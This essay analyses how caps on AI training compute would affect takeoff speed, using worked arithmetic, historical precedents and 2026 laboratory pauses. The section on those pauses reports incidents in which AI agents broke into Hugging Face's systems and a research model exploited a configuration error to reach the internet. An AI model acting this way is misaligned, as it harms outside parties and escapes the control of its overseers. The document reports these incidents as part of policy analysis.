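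Two rough calculations put the effective compute of the largest runs in late 2026 at around 10^29 FLOP, measured with 2020 algorithms. Suleyman, in *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, puts the training compute of the largest 2025 models at over 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 is 5 × 10^26. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's effective compute was about 1.2 × 10^29. Starting instead from Crox's 10^27 and multiplying by 12 twice gives 1.4 × 10^29. The agreement is partly luck, because the two calculations imply different amounts of algorithmic progress before 2025.

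Measured from 10^29, the estimates lie very far apart:

| Estimate | Requirement for 20% of tasks | Requirement for 100% | Distance left to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's best guess, 2023 | 10^32 | 10^36 | 7 OOM |
| Crox's update, 2025 | 2 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^32 | 3.3 OOM |
| Kokotajlo's preferred settings | 3 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^29 | 0.5 OOM |

If the largest training runs keep growing 12-fold a year, they will cover the remaining half an order of magnitude to Kokotajlo's number in about five months. If AI still cannot do all cognitive work then, his number was too low. In his best guess, Davidson expected investment to surge once AI could readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, but it has already surged. Either AI has reached that level with far less compute than he expected, or investment surged before AI reached it.

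The horizon has also become easier to judge. METR measures how long a task a model can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. Alexander notes that by February 2026 models could do most tasks that take people seconds, were working through those that take hours, and had nearly reached those that take a day. These models were not transformative, so a horizon of seconds is too short. Horizons of years look unnecessary, since people can divide most long projects into shorter pieces. The AI Futures Project has dropped the comparison with the brain and sets the compute requirement by extrapolating METR's results. It first judges what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder, then estimates how much effective compute a model would need to reach that length.

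All this makes a low compute requirement more likely than it seemed in 2023. It does not rule out a high one, and according to Alexander, current estimates for human-level AI run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. But Gloor argued in 2023 that anyone who opposed a cap because transformative AI would need more compute than the ramp-up would provide had to be very confident of that. He considered such confidence unwarranted then, and it is harder to justify now.

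### Critics of a single threshold

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades, thought that the method behind Bio Anchors could not work. He argued that there is no reason to expect guesses about a process nobody understands to be close to the truth, and that averaging them does not help. He also expected new kinds of AI whose advantage nobody could express as a multiple of compute. Alexander compares this to aeroplanes, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could build in 1920. If Yudkowsky is right about these new kinds of AI, no amount of FLOP with 2020 algorithms corresponds to transformative AI, so forecasters cannot estimate one.

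*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* sides with Yudkowsky. More than 90% of the computation in Cotra's evolutionary guess comes from nematodes, which are tiny worms, and the post argues that this is a sign the whole guessing process had lost touch with reality. Alexander had already answered that the extreme guesses cancel out, since removing every guess except the one based on a human brain with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast. That defends the average but gives no independent reason to believe the remaining guess.

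The same post's second objection, which bears directly on caps, is that developers can now improve a finished model's answers by letting it think for longer, which uses compute when the model runs instead of when it trains. GPT-5 probably had at most ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had about a hundred times its predecessor's. A reader answered that longer thinking soon costs more than hiring people to do the work. Even so, the amount of training a model needs for a given task clearly depends on how long it is allowed to think.

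Davidson had allowed for this trade-off. He thought that letting models think longer could lower the training requirement for full automation by 1 to 3 OOM, or possibly more. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times as large. Davidson also estimated that by the time anyone trained a system at 10^36 FLOP, the world would have enough chips to run about ten trillion copies of it. Under a cap on training, the stock of chips keeps growing, and developers can use it to let permitted models think longer. The training requirement may therefore fall towards the limit while the cap is in force.

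Another complication is that Davidson's model leaves out data. If developers lack good training material for certain tasks, more compute may not help much until someone produces that material. Progress may also come in jumps. Davidson put about a 6% probability on a jump near human level worth more than ten years of earlier progress, which could carry AI across even a wide gap very quickly.

These objections are good reasons to distrust any particular estimate of the compute requirement. They matter less when comparing a low requirement with a high one, as long as more effective compute still produces more capable AI. Each capability can have its own requirement, and "takeoff" then refers to the range of effective compute in which most of the important requirements fall.

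### A worked example

The following example is the author's own arithmetic, not a forecast. It uses invented requirements to isolate the effect of a cap.

We assume that effective compute grows each year by 0.48 OOM (3x) from better algorithms, 0.36 OOM (2.3x) from the growing chip stock and 0.34 OOM (2.2x) from the largest run's rising share of that stock. These are close to the measured rates, and the share includes gains from longer runs and better utilisation. The share can rise by another 1.5 OOM (about 32x) before it reaches its limit. We also assume that takeoff spans 3 OOM and that AI does not speed up research. Takeoff then runs from 2 to 5 OOM above today's effective compute if the requirement is low, and from 7 to 10 OOM above it if the requirement is high.

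Without a cap, effective compute grows by 0.48 + 0.36 + 0.34 = 1.18 OOM a year. The share reaches its limit after 1.5 / 0.34 = 4.4 years, when effective compute is 5.2 OOM above today's, and growth then slows to 0.84 OOM a year. With the low requirement, takeoff starts and ends before the share reaches its limit and lasts 3 / 1.18 = 2.5 years. With the high requirement, it starts after that point and lasts 3 / 0.84 = 3.6 years.

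Now suppose a cap begins today and lasts three years. Training compute stays level, while algorithms raise effective compute by 3 × 0.48 = 1.44 OOM. The chip stock grows by 3 × 0.36 = 1.08 OOM, so the largest run's share of it falls by the same amount. When the cap ends, the share can rise by 1.5 + 1.08 = 2.58 OOM. Raising it at the old pace of 0.34 OOM a year would take 7.6 years. If developers instead made the whole increase in one year, effective compute would grow by 2.58 + 0.84 = 3.42 OOM that year.

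The table also includes a cap during which the world adds no chips, and a cap that never ends. Dates are in years from today, and the lengths are calculated from unrounded dates.

| Case | Takeoff with low requirement | Length | Takeoff with high requirement | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1.7 to 4.2 | 2.5 years | 6.5 to 10.1 | 3.6 years |
| Three-year cap, catch-up at the old pace | 3.5 to 6.0 | 2.5 years | 7.7 to 10.3 | 2.5 years |
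| Three-year cap, catch-up in one year | 3.2 to 4.2 | 1.0 year | 6.5 to 10.1 | 3.6 years |
| Three-year cap with chips frozen, catch-up at the old pace | 3.5 to 6.0 | 2.5 years | 7.8 to 11.4 | 3.6 years |
| Cap never lifted | 4.2 to 10.4 | 6.3 years | 14.6 to 20.8 | 6.3 years |

With the low compute requirement, the cap's effect on takeoff depends on how fast developers catch up once it ends. If they resume at the old pace, takeoff starts 1.8 years later and lasts as long as it would have without a cap. If they catch up in a year, takeoff starts 1.5 years later but ends almost on the original date, so it is two and a half times as fast.

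When the requirement is high, the opposite happens. A rapid catch-up makes no difference to takeoff, because by year 4.4, two years before takeoff begins, developers are back on the path they would have followed without a cap. A slow catch-up shortens takeoff. Developers are still raising their share of the world's chips in year 10, whereas without the cap they would have finished by year 4.4. The cap therefore delays part of that increase until takeoff.

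Freezing the chip stock removes that effect because developers have no more share left to use up than they had at the start. Takeoff lasts as long as it would have originally, but starts 1.8 years later with the low requirement and 1.3 years later with the high one. The permanent cap gives by far the slowest takeoff, at 3 / 0.48 = 6.3 years, because only algorithms are still improving. That length is the same for both requirements, but the starting dates are ten years apart.

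### When catch-up and takeoff coincide

A temporary cap on training compute shortens takeoff if the catch-up after the cap is lifted happens during takeoff and makes effective compute grow faster in that period than it would have without the cap. If catch-up finishes before takeoff begins, the cap doesn't change how long takeoff lasts.

Applying this rule means comparing the effective compute needed to start takeoff with the effective compute at which catch-up ends. After the three-year cap, a one-year catch-up ends 1.44 + 3.42 = 4.9 OOM above today. That is well past the start of takeoff in the low case (2 OOM) but short of it in the high case (7 OOM). Catch-up at the old pace ends at 10.4 OOM, which is past the end of takeoff even in the high case. With chips frozen, it ends at 6.6 OOM, just before takeoff starts in the high case.

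A longer cap moves the end of catch-up further out, because more chips accumulate. In the example, a one-year catch-up would reach the high takeoff after any cap longer than about five and a half years. If catch-up happens at the old pace, it would do so after a cap of little more than one year. A high requirement therefore protects against a short cap followed by a quick recovery, but much less against a long cap or a slow recovery.

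*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* has nearly the same dividing line. Raising investment earlier does not change the maximum speed of takeoff if investment reaches its maximum before takeoff, but raising it makes takeoff significantly faster if investment is still below its maximum when takeoff begins. In both models, the effect depends on how much room for growth developers still have when takeoff starts.

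The published estimates are less clear-cut than the two invented requirements. Davidson's best guess in 2023 was that takeoff would start 3 OOM above today's 10^29 and end 7 OOM above it, so it would begin during the ramp-up and end after it. At the example's growth rates, takeoff would last 4.0 years without a cap and 3.1 years after a three-year cap with a one-year catch-up.

With Crox's requirement, takeoff has already begun and 3.3 OOM remain. These would take 2.8 years without a cap and 3.5 years with a three-year cap and a one-year catch-up, so a cap imposed in the middle of takeoff makes it longer. But the total length doesn't show that the last 1.9 OOM, when time is probably most valuable, would take under seven months instead of nineteen.

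### What the example assumes

The exact figures are more sensitive to the inputs than the rule is. The latest measurements of the chip stock suggest that it grows by about 0.40 OOM a year instead of 0.36. If the share's growth is lowered to 0.30 OOM a year to keep the total the same, the uncapped high takeoff lasts 3.4 years instead of 3.6, and the comparisons don't change.

How much further the share can rise matters more. The 1.5 OOM figure is generous, since it is roughly the step from Grok 4 to a run on every chip OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If only 1 OOM is available, the ramp-up ends partway through the low takeoff, which then lasts 3.1 years without a cap. A three-year cap would shorten the takeoff to 2.5 years even if developers caught up at the old pace.

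Assuming steady growth in the chip stock is another simplification. If chip production slowed, takeoff would take longer in the cases where transformative AI needs a lot of compute, and a cap late in the decade would build up less overhang than one today. A cap could also reduce chip orders, which would bring the result closer to the row where the chip stock is frozen.

The example assumes that both takeoffs span 3 OOM. Davidson thought a high compute requirement would probably come with a wider span, which would make the difference between the two uncapped takeoffs larger than the table shows. The example also assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate with or without a cap. If a software overhang built up instead, effective compute would be lower when the cap ended, and the later jump could be bigger.

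The most important factor the table omits is AI's own contribution to research. In Davidson's simulations, it shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, mostly by speeding up the later part. Including it would shorten takeoff in every case in the table, but by different amounts, because each cap leaves a different number of chips free to run AI researchers.

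## What happens when a cap is lifted

In the worked example, developers took either one year or most of a decade to use up the chips that had accumulated under a three-year cap. The actual time would depend on what stops them from training a model hundreds of times larger than their last one, and on whether the rules change all at once.

### Resuming, jumping back and the cases in between

AI Impacts describes two limiting models of what happens after a cap is lifted: progress resumes at the old rate, or it jumps back to the original path. The cases in between can be described by the fraction of the lost ground that a developer recovers and the time the recovery takes. Progress in these cases can be alarmingly fast even if no developer ever fully catches up. Suppose a cap sets a developer back three years, and it recovers only half of that, all in the first year after the cap is lifted. In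 that year it makes 2.5 years' worth of progress, one year at the ordinary rate plus 1.5 years of recovery, but it stays 1.5 years behind its original path permanently.

The same fraction determines how much of its lead a leading company loses by pausing alone. A three-month pause shortens the lead by three months if the company recovers none of the lost progress afterward, and by very little if it recovers nearly all of it. Anyone who expects a leader to lose little for that reason should also expect a jump in capabilities when a long cap on the whole industry is lifted.

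AI Impacts asks how much weaker a model would have been if someone had done a training run the size of GPT-4's in 2018. It would probably have been a good deal weaker, but developers would be at less of a disadvantage after a cap is lifted. A team in 2018 would have lacked five years of better algorithms as well as experience with large runs. After a cap, developers would have whatever algorithms researchers had found in the meantime and would lack only the experience.

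Another question in the post is whether a laboratory could do a training run of 10^28 FLOP quickly and without wasting most of the compute. In 2023, no one had nearly enough hardware. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's chips could have performed that many operations in about five months if the company had used them for nothing else, so the remaining doubts are mostly about engineering and experience.

### Can developers skip the intermediate runs?

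AI Impacts argues that a 10^28 run would go better if the developer had done a 10^27 run a year earlier, but does not claim to know how much better. Some faults in the hardware or the training method appear only at large scale, and a developer that meets all of them in one enormous run may lose months of work. At one extreme, money might convert smoothly into compute and compute into capability; at the other, spending on a run much larger than any before it might bring almost no benefit.

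Developers' behaviour before any cap is weak evidence for the second possibility. In the early 2020s, rich companies could have bought far more chips than they used for their largest models, but they didn't. Perhaps they expected the extra compute to be wasted. But they may also have doubted that the resulting model would earn back its cost. That doubt would be smaller after a cap, because several rivals would already own the chips and fear being last.

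The previous section's example can show how much the size of the steps matters. When the three-year cap ends, developers there can do a run 380 times the permitted size (2.58 OOM), and the growing chip stock adds another 0.36 OOM a year. Now assume that each run takes nine months and starts only when the one before it has finished. Treating the steps as smooth growth gives these times:

| Largest workable step from one run to the next | Growth of training compute per year | Time until the overhang is gone |
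|---|---|---|
| 3x | 0.64 OOM | 9.3 years |
| 10x | 1.33 OOM | 2.7 years |
| 30x | 1.97 OOM | 1.6 years |
| 100x | 2.67 OOM | 1.1 years |

Without a cap, training compute in the example grows by 0.70 OOM a year. Steps of 10x to 100x seem the most plausible, and they would mean two to four times the normal growth for one to three years. Each of OpenAI's early generations used about a hundred times the compute of the one before, but they came one to three years apart, and the company trained many smaller models between them. Steps as small as 3x would be very cautious for a developer with idle chips and impatient competitors.

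Connecting enough chips for one large run is a separate difficulty. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 chips in its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If each chip did the work of 2.5 H100s, the run used the equivalent of at least 250,000 H100s, while OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million in total at the end of 2025. A run several times as large would need chips that are now spread over many sites and busy with other work. Data centres built during a cap might be even less suitable, since their owners would have little reason to pay for the fast connections such a run needs.

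However, a cap on training compute limits the number of operations but not how many chips can perform them at once. The largest known data centre, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation, would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 46 hours. Engineers could legally practise on very large clusters for a day or two at a time. They would not encounter the problems that appear only after weeks of training, but they would be much better prepared than if they had never used such a cluster.

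### What stronger models would have supplied

A cap also denies developers the benefits of the models it forbids. AI Impacts lists revenue, which pays for the next expansion, and the promise of greater abilities, which attracts investors. Strong models help a laboratory recruit and keep researchers, and they draw more people to the approach that produced them. They also supply data, either by generating it or through the people who use them. For example, a chatbot's developer learns how people talk to it and what keeps them interested. AI tools may also speed up research.

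A cap would weaken each of these by a different amount. Developers could keep selling the permitted models and collecting data from their users, so they would lose only the extra revenue and the data on harder tasks that larger models would have brought. They might find it harder to replace researchers who left, because students who chose another career during a five-year cap would not be available when it ended. A ban on deployment alone would have nearly the opposite effect, because developers could still learn from training ever larger models but would earn nothing from them.

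AI progress can also slow further progress, because stronger models may frighten people into supporting regulation or persuading a company to hold back. A cap postpones those warnings together with the models. AI Impacts still judges that, on balance, AI progress speeds up further progress, which makes a full return to the original path less realistic. That seems right for the level developers eventually reach, but it has less bearing on the first year or two after a cap ends, when they would be using chips they already own.

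### How the restriction ends

Even a developer able to catch up within a year can do so only if the cap ends suddenly. AI Impacts thinks a sudden end is plausible but far from inevitable, and lists several ways this could happen. The law may expire on a fixed date if nobody renews it. It may end once a stated condition is met, as Pachocki's proposed limits would. A government may repeal it because opinions about AI have changed, or because a foreign advance has alarmed it, as the Soviet Union's Sputnik satellite alarmed Americans in 1957. A court may also find the law illegal.

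These endings give developers different amounts of notice. If they know the expiry date, they can order chips, connect sites and prepare data in advance, then start a very large training run as soon as the cap expires. A court ruling could surprise them, and they might need months to prepare. A foreign advance could be just as sudden, but it would give them the strongest motive to hurry, and the government that imposed the cap might help them exceed it.

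Developers may also evade a cap that remains in force by hiding large runs or moving to another country. AI Impacts points out that authorities can monitor all runs above 10^26 FLOP much more easily than all runs above 10^20. Any fixed threshold becomes harder to police as more organisations acquire enough compute to exceed it, unless monitoring improves as quickly.

Jeffrey Heninger argued in 2023 that governments seldom lift a ban completely. The coalition that passed it usually still exists when it is due to expire, while the industry that opposed it has lost money and influence. If a ban does end, rules stricter than those before the ban often replace it. In 1974, for example, the American National Academy of Sciences stopped experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar lifted the general ban a year later but prohibited some experiments and set guidelines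 for others. Researchers have since relaxed some of the guidelines, but the field is still more tightly regulated than it was before the ban.

Heninger also cites a study of American state referendums with close results. The chance that a policy was still in force fell to about 40% over a few decades and then levelled off. This supports his argument about caps of a few years, but it also means that most of these policies eventually disappeared. A cap on AI training might be less durable than the average ban, because the companies under it would still be selling the permitted models, perhaps at a growing profit, and each year's new chips would increase what they could gain from repeal.

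Raising the cap gradually avoids the jump, but the overhang lasts for years. Suppose the government in the example ends the three-year freeze by raising the cap fivefold a year, the rate at which training compute grew before the freeze. Training compute would then never grow faster than it did before. But the chip stock would keep growing too, so after three years of increases developers could still do a run 36 times the permitted size, and the overhang would take 7.6 years to disappear. Repealing the cap before then would release the remaining overhang. Raising the cap from the first day would be safer in this respect. If it rose 2.3-fold a year, as fast as the chip stock, the overhang would not grow beyond the 32-fold room for growth that developers had at the start. AI Impacts also suggests planning what will replace the cap, such as safety audits of large training runs.

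### The search for precedents

Heninger looked for earlier technologies that had gone through a pause of this kind. He examined several hundred graphs, most of them showing cost and production over time, from one collection of 21 detailed case studies and another of 135 entries. A match needed a clear trend, then a stop with an external cause such as a war or a law, and then rapid growth back to the trend. That growth had to come from a better input, just as better chips would speed up AI. He also considered products that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

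Heninger's closest match was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and then made little progress until 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. The record rose extremely fast over the next two years but did not quite reach the old trend line before it stopped again. Heninger adds that the field was tiny, with even the most expensive cars costing no more than tens of millions of dollars. If more had depended on the record, someone might have put a jet engine in a car sooner.

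Other graphs had the expected shape, but not because a cap had been lifted. Optical cable capacity stalled because the next generation needed three simultaneous technical changes instead of one, then returned to its trend. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts as new designs replaced those that had reached their limits. Alcohol seemed a more promising example because the United States banned it from 1920 to 1933 while industrial methods improved, but Heninger could not find comparable prices from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost.

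A reader then proposed warships as an example. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 practically ended the building of new battleship fleets until it lapsed in 1936, and the great powers built enormous numbers of ships in the following decade. By the reader's count, which treats a small escort carrier as 0.3 of a large one, the United States went from about 7 aircraft carriers at the start of World War II to 61 in 1945. Each carrier was also far more powerful, because aircraft had improved greatly while the treaty was in force. Britain and Italy also evaded the treaty, Britain by using a loophole and Italy by misreporting the weight of its ships.

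Heninger checked figures for the total tonnage of many navies from 1865 to 2011. They seemed to show an overhang for the United States and possibly Italy, but not for the other great powers. He later concluded that the figures were unreliable because they mixed warships with supply vessels and in places seemed wrong by a factor of ten. More importantly, countries build warships mainly because of the international situation. The United States would have built many carriers during a war with Japan even if no treaty had limited its fleet before.

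He therefore concludes that technologies do not typically develop an overhang. Besides the durability of bans, he offers two explanations. New technologies depend on hype, and once a ban has dispelled it, investors leave quickly and talented people more slowly. Manufacturers also improve an input less if one of its main buyers has to stop buying it, which would apply to AI chips much more than it did to jet engines. He expects AI progress to resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause, though he still considers an overhang plausible enough to worry about.

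Heninger's survey is weaker evidence than its several hundred graphs suggest, because most of the technologies never went through an externally imposed pause. He doesn't report how many did, and he discusses only a handful. If there were five proper tests and none ended in full catch-up, the true frequency of full catch-up could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level.

The cases also differ from AI. To use a jet engine, someone had to design a new kind of car, whereas a developer with more chips can train a larger version of a model it already knows how to build. AI companies can also spend many thousands of times as much as the record-breakers did. Another reader replied to Heninger that deep learning researchers have often beaten the best results soon after hardware upgrades by trying methods the new machines made possible. Those upgrades didn't follow a ban, but they are closer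 to the lifting of a compute cap than the car and alcohol cases are. The survey is a fair reason not to expect a complete return to the old trend, but it gives little reason to rule out a year or two of unusually fast growth, as happened with the land speed record.

### The laboratory pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their frontier training in 2026, and for once the evidence comes from AI itself.

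| Company and time | What stopped | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to the environments used in reinforcement learning | About a month | Faulty environments returned after repair |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest runs | Large run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks | Most of it running again by 31 August |
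| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Start planned for January |

OpenAI's summer pause followed a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI said it had used the two weeks to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued while the largest planned runs were on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then lifted the restriction in stages. Smaller work resumed first under stricter controls, the large run followed on 28 August, and some small experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

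GPT-6 Astra came out two days after that account and six days after the restart. Its release is not evidence of rapid catch-up, because the large runs that OpenAI held back longest were for future versions of Astra and could hardly have contributed to this one.

Anthropic was the second leading laboratory to disclose such a pause, as Nolan (2026) reported. It stopped only the higher-risk environments, which are simulated tasks used in reinforcement learning. Some of these were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring at the end of August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The April freeze, which was narrower still, stopped changes to the environments. During that freeze, the company found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using.

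In September OpenAI stopped training again, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes how the company set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments and repaired the flaws they found. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. But OpenAI planned to begin a new run with more alignment measures rather than restart the one in which the incident happened, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. The pause may therefore have delayed OpenAI by more than 11 days, because some of the earlier training was lost. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra,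 after postponing GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

Anthropic's pretraining delay is the closest of these to a cap, since it holds back the largest kind of run. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the delay has not ended and that the company will extend it if progress on security is unsatisfactory in January. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. If they stay there, Anthropic may progress more slowly after January than it would have otherwise, however many chips it has.

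Anthropic and its critics disagree about how much time it will lose from the six-week pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei comparing the delay with a lead over Chinese models that is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The comparison makes sense only if Anthropic cannot quickly recover the time. Amodei accepts that smaller-scale research will make up for some of the delay, but far from all of it. Lifland estimates a setback of only two to three days, mainly because research continues, which implies that at least 93% of the delay does not affect when dangerous capabilities arrive. Neither view is based on observing what happened after a restart.

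Outsiders may never be able to settle the matter. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the actual one. The post still accepts that the company moved something, because its stock-market prospectus of 26 October already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, so customers would hardly have noticed a pause.

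These pauses were too short to test the overhang argument, even if we had perfect information about them. If the chip stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows by 4% in two weeks and 11% in six, compared with 16-fold over three years. A developer that returned from a six-week pause and immediately used all the additional chips would train a model 11% larger. Nobody could detect that effect, because release dates shift by months for other reasons. The pauses also didn't force any developer to skip an intermediate training run.

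The pauses were also too short to cause the losses Heninger describes. Researchers do not change careers and companies do not cancel half-built data centres over a few weeks' delay. Investors bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares 24 days after reading in its prospectus that it had postponed training.

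## Algorithmic progress while training runs are capped

The effect of a cap on training runs depends largely on how fast algorithms improve while it lasts. If algorithmic efficiency keeps rising, each unit of compute that developers add after the cap ends yields more effective compute than it would have before, but if efficiency stalls, the cap holds back both physical compute and algorithmic efficiency.

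The earlier worked example assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Changing only that rate gives these results for the low compute requirement:

| Yearly growth of efficiency | Gain in effective compute during a three-year cap | Length of takeoff without a cap | Length of takeoff under a permanent cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 3.4x | 4.2 years | 17 years |
| 3x | 27x | 2.5 years | 6.3 years |
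| 10x | 1,000x | 1.8 years | 3.0 years |

Each of the three rates has support in recent research. The cap may also change the rate. If efficiency triples each year without a cap but grows only 1.5-fold a year under one, a permanent cap lengthens takeoff from 2.5 years to 17.

### How much compute past innovations needed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two openly documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, or in their direct predecessors. For each innovation, it adds up the floating-point operations (FLOP) in all the training runs that the original publication describes, and records the speed of the hardware. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips.

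Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations. Most of these nine do the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers can check the result without training a whole model. Some still needed many chips at once. For example, researchers tested ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's memory across chips, on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

Counting the catalogue's entries that would have fitted under caps of different sizes gives:

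| Cap on the operations behind one innovation | Innovations still possible, of all 36 | Innovations still possible, of the 8 from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 14 | 0 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 18 | 0 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 | 1 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 | 3 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 36 | 8 |

A cap at the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100s per developer. These counts are the basis for the paper's view that caps alone would not slow progress dramatically. They may overstate the effect of a cap, because researchers who faced one could have done fewer or smaller runs.

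The last column suggests that a very tight cap might slow research. Excluding innovations that needed almost no operations, the compute used to develop an innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while compute per dollar has grown only about 1.3-fold a year. If the trend continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and the paper acknowledges that caps at that level may slow progress. But researchers may have used more compute because they had more. A cap near today's frontier would also not have prevented any innovation in the catalogue, since the entry that used the most compute took less than a thousandth of what went into Grok 4.

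### Small experiments and large models

The catalogue has gaps that the paper acknowledges. Publications seldom mention failed experiments, closed laboratories do not publish their best methods, and the count leaves out reinforcement learning. The most serious gap is that the catalogue mostly misses the cost of testing whether ideas still work on large models. Researchers usually introduce an idea with experiments on small models, which the catalogue counts, but others later spend far more testing it on large ones.

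Developers' spending suggests that the second cost is large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with a similar ratio at several Chinese companies. Half of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, roughly the share it gave to research, could repeat every experiment in the catalogue in about 75 minutes. Either OpenAI wastes most of its research compute, or it uses that compute to learn things it could not learn from small experiments.

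Small experiments can make an innovation look more or less useful than it would be at large scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale. By contrast, training a model to reason before it answers would probably have been wasted on GPT-2, but became very valuable in models the size of GPT-4. A researcher who could only use small models might have tried it once and given up.

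How much this would hamper research depends on the model size the rules allow. Under a cap at today's frontier, researchers could test new methods at the full permitted size, and run more of these tests each year as chips accumulated. They would lack evidence only about larger models, which nobody would be allowed to train anyway. So the inability to test methods at larger scales is a weak reason to expect stagnation in the permitted models. It matters more after the cap ends, because untested methods would make it even harder to skip the intermediate training runs.

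### A model in which experiments set the pace

If algorithmic research does depend on large amounts of compute, it should slow down when compute grows more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out the consequences for METR's measure of AI ability, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Their model has two equations:

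task length = F(A × C)

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. F is some function that turns effective compute into task length, and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research. A positive β means each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last.

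Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g_A = k × E^λ / A^β. If experimental compute E grows at a steady rate g_E, then g_A falls whenever A^β grows faster than E^λ and rises whenever A^β grows more slowly. It therefore settles where the two grow equally fast, which means β × g_A = λ × g_E, so g_A = (λ/β) × g_E.

From 2019 to 2025 task length and compute both grew at steady rates. Whitfill and colleagues infer that 1% more effective compute always lengthens tasks by the same percentage, γ. With g_C for the growth rate of training compute, this gives:

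growth rate of task length = γ × (g_C + (λ/β) × g_E)

If training compute and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, task length grows at the rate γ × (1 + λ/β) × g. Since γ, λ and β are constants, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length.

To check the first step, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in each family share algorithms and differ mainly in compute. Task length rose with compute at about the same rate in both families, over roughly four orders of magnitude. They call this evidence limited because it comes from only two families and the curve flattens slightly at the top.

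The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute keeps growing at about the old rate until 2028 and then slows. Under these projections, AI completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. Reaching 80% reliability on those tasks is delayed by seven years, because models would reach it later, so more of the remaining progress would fall in the slow period. If the flattening at the top of the curve is real, the delays get longer. For one-week tasks at 50% reliability, the delay grows from two years to seven.

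The starting date of 2029 already looks late. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers on some problems that the researchers had 40 hours to work on. Those were optimisation problems with clear scores, which suit AI unusually well, but a month of work is only about four times as long as 40 hours. The gap between the two forecast dates is more informative than either date.

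The model also assumes that experimental compute is the only input to research, so more or better researchers, human or artificial, could not make algorithms improve faster without more chips. This assumption rules out a software-only explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms at an accelerating pace on a fixed stock of hardware. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their forecasts to the period before any such explosion. In a variant with human researchers as a second input, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of task length by about 45% instead of 50%.

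### Gains that depend on scale

Both equations assume that a better algorithm is worth the same factor at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that pretraining efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and tried to trace that gain to individual innovations. They removed innovations from a small transformer and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same score. Together, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. Adding published estimates for the others brought the total to less than 100-fold.

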